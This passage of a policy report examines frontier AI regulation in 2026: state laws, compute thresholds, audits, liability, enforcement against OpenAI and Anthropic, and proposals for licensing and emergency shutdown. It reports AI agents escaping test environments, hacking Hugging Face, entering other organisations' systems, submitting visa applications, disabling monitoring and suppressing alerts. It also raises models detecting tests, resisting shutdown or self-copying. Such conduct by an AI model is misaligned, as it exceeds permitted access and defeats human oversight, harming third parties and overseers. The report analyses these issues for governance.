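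The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps some features that California's law lacks. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, to administer the law. Those developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and name contacts for officials. That would have helped in a case like Australia's, where OpenAI sent its warning to a public email address. The office can also write new rules on reporting and publication, so New York can adjust some requirements without passing another law.

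New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. The Illinois bill has one, but it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring independent checks. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier AI safety. It can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict their notes.

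The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules and assess its internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and name the people who did the work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The engrossed bill is inconsistent about which version state officials can see. One clause gives them the redacted report on request, while another is written as if they may hold a full copy.

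This will be the first compulsory audit of frontier developers in the United States, but its scope is limited. Auditors will check whether the company met its duties on frameworks, transparency and internal risk assessments. They will not have to decide whether its models are safe or its framework is adequate, so a company could pass by meeting its own low standards. The audit also need not cover every incident report, because the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the bill. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, the same conflict of interest that distorted factory audits in Gujarat.

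Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are similar and leading developers operate in all three states. If Congress passed an equivalent law, Illinois could let companies comply with the federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law also required independent audits. New York would let companies follow federal law instead only for incident reports. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam says focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblowers.

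### Whom the thresholds miss

Lawmakers use computing power as a threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ on the same data, it would need about 1.1 trillion weights. Later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, counts towards the total as well.

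Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. The state laws would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

A company can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The AI Act's recitals count the computing power used to generate such training data. The state definitions do not mention it, so whether it counts under them is open to dispute. The European Commission can also designate an efficient model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no such risk.

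All four laws cover models with general abilities, so specialised models may fall outside them, whatever their size. A system trained only to design proteins probably would, even if it were more useful than a chatbot to someone building a biological weapon. Companies that only use another developer's model also generally fall outside the laws' duties.

The revenue test protects small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. In New York, it would still have to publish basic information about a released model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework, and the law's main penalties apply only to large developers. The California and Illinois laws have the same gap. The test also uses revenue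 from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

New York also planned to use a cost threshold originally, covering only models that took over $100 million of computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers dropped that threshold to match California. New York still exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

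### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

The accord has four layers of checks. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for them, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

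| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
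| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee both sets of reports and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers resemble the way banks and listed companies check themselves, and they cover much that the state laws leave out. For example, California and New York do not require an external auditor. The controls should also include monitoring for models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer.

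The accord does not define an independent auditor, set qualifications, prescribe a method or require anyone to publish the results. A developer could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow task, keep the report private and still comply. The timetable is also tight. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the simplest audit takes weeks to a few months, so a board committee that meets in January may have little more than a contract and a plan to review.

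The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose their auditors. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise of this kind. It objects that the accord lists the companies' responsibilities but puts no limits on the government, which could respond to a supposed breach with whatever powers it likes. It also points out that a new developer could decline to sign. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

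### Testing before release

No federal law requires the government to test a frontier model before its developer releases it. Existing arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Trump expanded this work on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agency's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted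 partners.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but points out that it creates lasting procedures, including classified tests and a review period before release. If Congress made testing compulsory, some of the necessary institutions would already exist.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. They briefed a small group of companies on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The test questions need to stay secret, but there seems to be less reason to withhold what kinds of danger the government tests for, or what happens when a model does badly. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process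 they knew so little about.

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October the force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

The Super Intelligence Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that they are planning a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could cover many of the near misses that the state definitions exclude. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, so the demand relies on whatever powers the government already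 has. The force gave itself 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

### China and the United Kingdom

China requires some checks before release. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard deals mainly with content, including political speech, discrimination and violations of privacy, rather than with whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A separate government framework, updated in 2025, discusses those dangers but is only guidance. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not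 cover many of the risks of internal deployment. Companies report to the state under these rules, and the public learns little about what the state finds.

The United Kingdom has no law specifically on frontier AI. Its government said in 2024 that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but it has relied on existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute has some of the most experienced government testers in the world and has examined models from several leading developers before release. It depends on the developers' cooperation because it has no statutory power to demand access or delay a release.

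## Can the rules be enforced?

A company that obeys the law only when doing so is profitable will compare its gain from breaking a rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. That chance may be small, because somebody must notice the violation, decide to act, prove the case and win any appeal. If each of these four steps succeeds half the time, the company pays for one violation in 16, so the penalty must be more than 16 times the gain to deter it.

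### What a fine means to a developer

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its revenue from April to June was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), though quarterly figures like this are usually unaudited. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

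Suppose a law required the $100 million safeguard from the earlier example. The table shows how likely each penalty would have to be for its expected cost to exceed the $100 million Anthropic would save by skipping the safeguard.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| EU maximum, based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Under $150 million | Over 67% |
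| One week of revenue in mid-2026 | $890 million | About 11% |
| EU maximum, based on a full year at the mid-2026 rate | $1.39 billion | About 7% |

The two EU figures differ because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's combined revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 was $5 billion, so 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue is less than $150 million. A percentage fine keeps up with a company's growth much better than a fixed one, but it still lags when revenue grows this fast.

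Besides any fine, a court can order a company to change how it works. If the company loses a week of sales while it complies, it may lose more than any fine in the first two rows.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relied on two legal claims much older than SB 53. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke this law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm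 from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

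OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it. He has a point, because other companies' models hacked real systems during testing, but that would not excuse OpenAI if its own precautions were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

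The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September. He complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If the case goes ahead, both sides will normally have to share relevant documents and let each other question witnesses. That could reveal who approved the return to testing on 7 July, which METR's investigation did not cover.

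Bonta wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled users against each entity, the penalty would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

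The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids. Local governments in California used the same theory to win a $305 million settlement from makers of lead paint, but the case took 19 years. A developer could release many generations of models before even a much shorter case ended.

California also has a financial reason to be lenient with AI developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and that about half of that investment was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued anyway, but he is an elected official and does not answer to the governor, who has to balance the budget.

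At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Fifteen states have also jointly demanded more information about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

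### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records of safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test go on to hack someone.

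The FTC can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A developer that advertised constant monitoring and then switched the monitors off could face a deception claim even if no AI law required monitoring.

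The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. More often it negotiates an order that binds the company for years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could make a developer's voluntary safety promises much more expensive to break. But the FTC cannot use its power over deception against a company that promised nothing, so strict enforcement may encourage developers to make vaguer promises.

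### The European Commission

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

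On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and developers sometimes did not seem to know what their own agents were doing.

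Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its sources are anonymous, and the Commission has confirmed only the requests for information.

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts disagree, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The Commission's argument is probably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, than for the prototype it never planned to launch.

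The Commission is preparing to enforce the rules. It is adding 38 people to its AI Office and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, which shows it is willing to punish large American companies, although President Trump accuses it of targeting them unfairly.

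### When honesty brings a lawsuit

Much of the evidence in these cases came from the companies. Bonta learned of the 80 losses of control from OpenAI, which is reviewing old tests for others. Developers will have a reason to stop looking for incidents if companies that look for and report them get sued while companies that don't look escape notice.

If the authorities discover one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for a hidden incident must be more than ten times the penalty for a reported one to make hiding more costly than reporting. Prosecutors could offer lower fines to developers that report promptly and repair the damage. American antitrust officials go further and let the first company that confesses to a cartel avoid prosecution. Leniency should reduce the punishment but not the compensation owed to victims, since their losses are the same whoever reported the incident. A developer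 that neglected to monitor its agents should not qualify for leniency merely because it had nothing to report.

### What a victim has to prove

People harmed by AI can sue without waiting for a regulator. Under negligence law, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The safeguard in the example easily meets this test, because it costs $100 million and prevents $500 million in expected harm. But the victim would have to show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

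Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Victims do not have to argue over what counts as reasonable care. The rule also gives a developer a reason to consider whether to run a dangerous test at all, since precautions would not protect it from paying if something went wrong.

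Critics of strict liability reply that a developer receives only part of the benefit from a useful model. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that did more good than harm. This objection is serious for a chatbot that millions of people use to study or write programs, but weaker for hacking tests with the safeguards off. Those tests resemble blasting, because the developer chooses when and where to run them and outsiders can do little to protect themselves. Florida relied on both negligence and strict liability when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm linked to ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

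Neither rule removes the need to prove causation. If a criminal used a chatbot, two textbooks and his own experience to make a weapon, his victims would have to show that the chatbot made a difference. The developer would argue that the criminal alone was responsible. Agents that act on their own leave clearer evidence. Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare their records and agree on what had happened, but a small business without good logs might never connect its losses to a developer.

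Victims who prove their case may still not be paid, because a developer with $10 billion cannot compensate people for $50 billion in harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters. Suppose each near miss had a one in ten chance of becoming a $50 billion disaster, and the same developer was responsible. The expected unpaid harm would be a tenth of $40 billion, so courts would have to award $4 billion in extra damages for each near miss to make up for it. American courts are unlikely to go that far, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A near miss that did $1 million in damage would therefore usually support less than $10 million in punitive damages.

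### Why insurers hesitate

Insurance could help with both problems by providing money for victims and charging careless developers more. With $10 billion of cover, the safeguard in the example would reduce the insurer's expected loss, and therefore a fair premium, by $100 million (1 per cent of the cover), so the developer would just break even. With $50 billion of cover, the premium would fall by $500 million, five times the cost of the safeguard. A law that required developers to carry enough insurance could therefore make safety profitable, if insurers were willing to sell the policy and able to judge the risk.

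Both conditions are doubtful. Anthropic has warned investors that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic incident because the damages could be so large, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. They also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, but one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies.

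American law requires nuclear power operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, but it caps their total liability. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. A cap is harder to defend, because the public would bear the losses above it. Insurance can also make a company less careful if its premium does not depend on its conduct, so insurers would need the kind of evidence that auditors collect.

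### Should passing an audit reduce liability?

Under SB 813, a California court can treat an audit as evidence of reasonable care but does not have to presume that an audited developer took reasonable care. Supporters of stronger protection for audited developers argue that developers need a reason to pay for voluntary audits and reveal their secrets to auditors. A company also deserves to know in advance what care the law expects, and a jury may judge a decision harshly when it knows that an accident followed.

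Liability protection can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would prevent $500 million in accident losses. A developer that expects to bear 30 per cent of those losses would save $150 million by installing it. If an audit certificate cut that share to 15 per cent, the developer would save only $75 million and would install the safeguard only if the auditor insisted. Liability protection therefore makes sense only if the audit is at least as demanding as the courts it replaces, which is doubtful while developers choose their own auditors.

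In the United States, federal approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks many lawsuits under state law, but approval of a brand-name drug's label usually does not. The protection for device makers follows a detailed government review before sale, not a private audit that the manufacturer arranged.

A narrower protection would be easier to justify. An audit could shield a developer from punitive damages but still let victims claim compensation. The protection would cover only the model version and risks that the auditors examined, and a developer that withheld evidence would lose it. A court could also give more weight to an audit at a higher assurance level. Developers would still benefit from submitting to an audit, but an audit that victims had no part in would not defeat their claims.

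### Who remains out of reach

A country can most easily punish a foreign developer that has customers or property there. The European Commission's requests went to Chinese as well as American companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission can threaten to cut off their access to European customers, but that threat means little to a company that sells nothing in Europe. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate a victim, but generally not foreign fines. The Canadian province of British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, may therefore have a better chance of collecting compensation through an American court than a foreign regulator would have of collecting a fine.

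Enforcement is also harder once a model's weights are published. The Commission can fine the developer of an openly released model that poses systemic risk, or order it to stop distributing the model, but neither step removes the copies on other people's computers. The person who strips out the safeguards may also be anonymous or in another country.

Some older laws can apply to models used only inside a company. California can bring a nuisance claim even if OpenAI's model was never on sale, but it has to show how the company's testing affected the public. To do that, officials first have to know what happened. The Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its internal agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents can do that, even the company's own records may be incomplete.

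### Agreements between countries

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint call for developers to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards and help verify compliance. Twenty-two leaders backed the call at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The call is not binding and does not specify which abilities would trigger international action.

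In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warning of problems, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. France signed this time, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. In the United States, the FTC might still act against companies that broke them if the promises had misled consumers.

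The United States and China are holding separate talks. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Axios reported that after President Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help one country warn the other about an agent that had crossed the border, but only if each government hears about such incidents in time. OpenAI took twelve weeks to email the Australian government.

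## Should governments be able to block or halt AI development?

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis for this and that a legal technology firm sued. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

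The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market. No American law written for AI gives officials that power, so the administration used a trade rule instead. Three proposals in Congress and a report for California's governor set out powers designed for AI, under which officials could approve models before release, work inside companies as evaluators, order emergency shutdowns, or limit the use of AI in AI research.

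### Testing and approval before release

Under a licensing system, a model's size or abilities trigger a review before release, even if nobody suspects a problem, and the company must supply evidence that the model is safe. Makers of new medicines already follow rules like this.

Licensing matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model behaves well in every test but often seems to recognise that it is being tested. A licensing agency could refuse permission until the company had better evidence that the model was safe, whereas an agency that can ban only models it can show to be dangerous would have to leave it on sale.

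Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of AI models in 2025. Their bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy a model's code, training data and weights on request, and would bar them from deploying the model if they did not take part in the testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

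Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if government testers miss their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would let the company release its model in that case. It points out that the agency's staffing limits how strong such a check can be. If the company had to wait instead, an understaffed agency could delay useful products for months.

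A company that was refused a licence could normally ask a federal court to overturn the decision as unlawful or arbitrary. But the model would usually stay off the market during the case, and it might be out of date by the time the company won.

The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. The evaluators would gather evidence, and the Commerce secretary would decide whether to block the model. If the company could not choose the evaluators or end their work, the evaluators would be in a much stronger position than the outside groups OpenAI has invited in. Disputes over access to trade secrets would probably still go to court.

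The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a check before release would not have prevented it. A check before internal use might have helped, but only if the law counted a hacking test as internal use.

### Emergency shutdown

Officials who want to stop a model that is already running normally have to show that it is dangerous. The proposals differ on how much danger officials must show and whether a judge has to agree first.

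California's proposal would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it while the challenge was pending. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed.

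Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, and that danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so the process need not be slow, but officials would have to explain highly technical evidence quickly.

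The threshold for harm could be a bigger obstacle than the judge. Even if OpenAI had told the government on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service, officials could hardly have shown that 50 people were about to die. California's alternative test, a serious risk of losing control, would have fitted the facts better. Fathom (2026) similarly said of an earlier federal bill that government should be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

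Officials should not have to wait until disaster is likely before they act. Suppose that shutting down a popular model for a week would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion, and would rule out an accident that would cost $50 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the accident that week is above 4 per cent. But if officials acted whenever the chance was just over 4 per cent, about 24 of every 25 shutdowns would be unnecessary. A narrower order, such as cutting off the model's internet access, would be easier to justify. If it cost $100 million and worked as well, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.2 per cent.

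A shutdown order works only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. California's report calls for more detailed preparation. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that it is hard to stop a model already running on servers outside the company's control.

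### Limits on automated AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. If AI systems did nearly all this work, each generation could help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress might then become too fast for anyone to check.

The mildest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, track how well AI systems can do AI research. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources it puts into developing them. It would also let CAISI require a certain level of human oversight. California's report recommends that the state be able to impose a cap. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes the cap as a limit on how much computing power a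 company can devote to having AIs do AI research.

A cap on the share of chips used for automated research would depend on good records. Officials would need to know how many chips a company had and which ones were running research agents. They would also have to decide whether to count the work of an engineer who accepts most of an agent's suggestions. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips may use 10 per cent of them for automated research. If its agents need half as many chips a year later to do the same work, those 10,000 chips will do twice as much research. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap to offset such gains, and the company could dispute both the records and the level of the cap.

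Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research would be easier to check, since it depends mainly on dates. It would also give evaluators time to study the model. But it would not limit how much research the company did with older models in the meantime.

### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

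The table draws mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash marks a point that the comparison does not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator, with powers for CAISI and the Commerce secretary |
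| Evaluator | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) | IVOs | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Blocking power | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government standards; Commerce secretary can block release |
| Automated AI research | A new category of catastrophic risk, with disclosure and audits | – | CAISI can limit the pace of improvement and require human oversight |
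| Liability | – | – | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| State law | Overrides only weaker laws | Does not override stronger laws | Does not override stronger laws |
| Start | July version: 180 days to write the main rules | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The details on disclosure and audits come from Politico's reporting, as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The 180-day deadlines come from *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes the July bill.

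Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and the only one that directly limits how fast companies develop AI. MONITOR gives the government the clearest control over releases. FRONTIER relies most on private verifiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, under its July version the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

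None of the three is likely to become law quickly. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

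### What California's report recommends

California may act sooner. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend stronger safety laws. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that Newsom asked how to require a "kill switch", an idea from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also wanted outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, and reports on more kinds of incident in which a company loses control of a model.

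The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, contains recommendations, not law. The legislature would have to pass bills before the state had any of the new powers. Its main proposals are:

- **State standards.** The state would set baseline safety, security and transparency standards for developers of advanced models, replacing the present system in which each company writes its own.
- **Mandatory verification.** Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and check companies throughout training, development and deployment. They would give the state their findings unredacted.
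- **Faster reports.** Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.
- **Emergency shutdown.** Companies would have to show that they could shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown that stayed in force while a court reviewed it, and would investigate afterwards.
- **Limits on automated AI research.** Companies would disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development, and the state could cap it.

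*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the California governor's office, presented the report as an answer to federal inaction. Newsom may run for president, so he has political reasons to draw the contrast with Trump. But his successor, Xavier Becerra, also supports the main ideas. According to CalMatters, Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

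### The case for stronger powers

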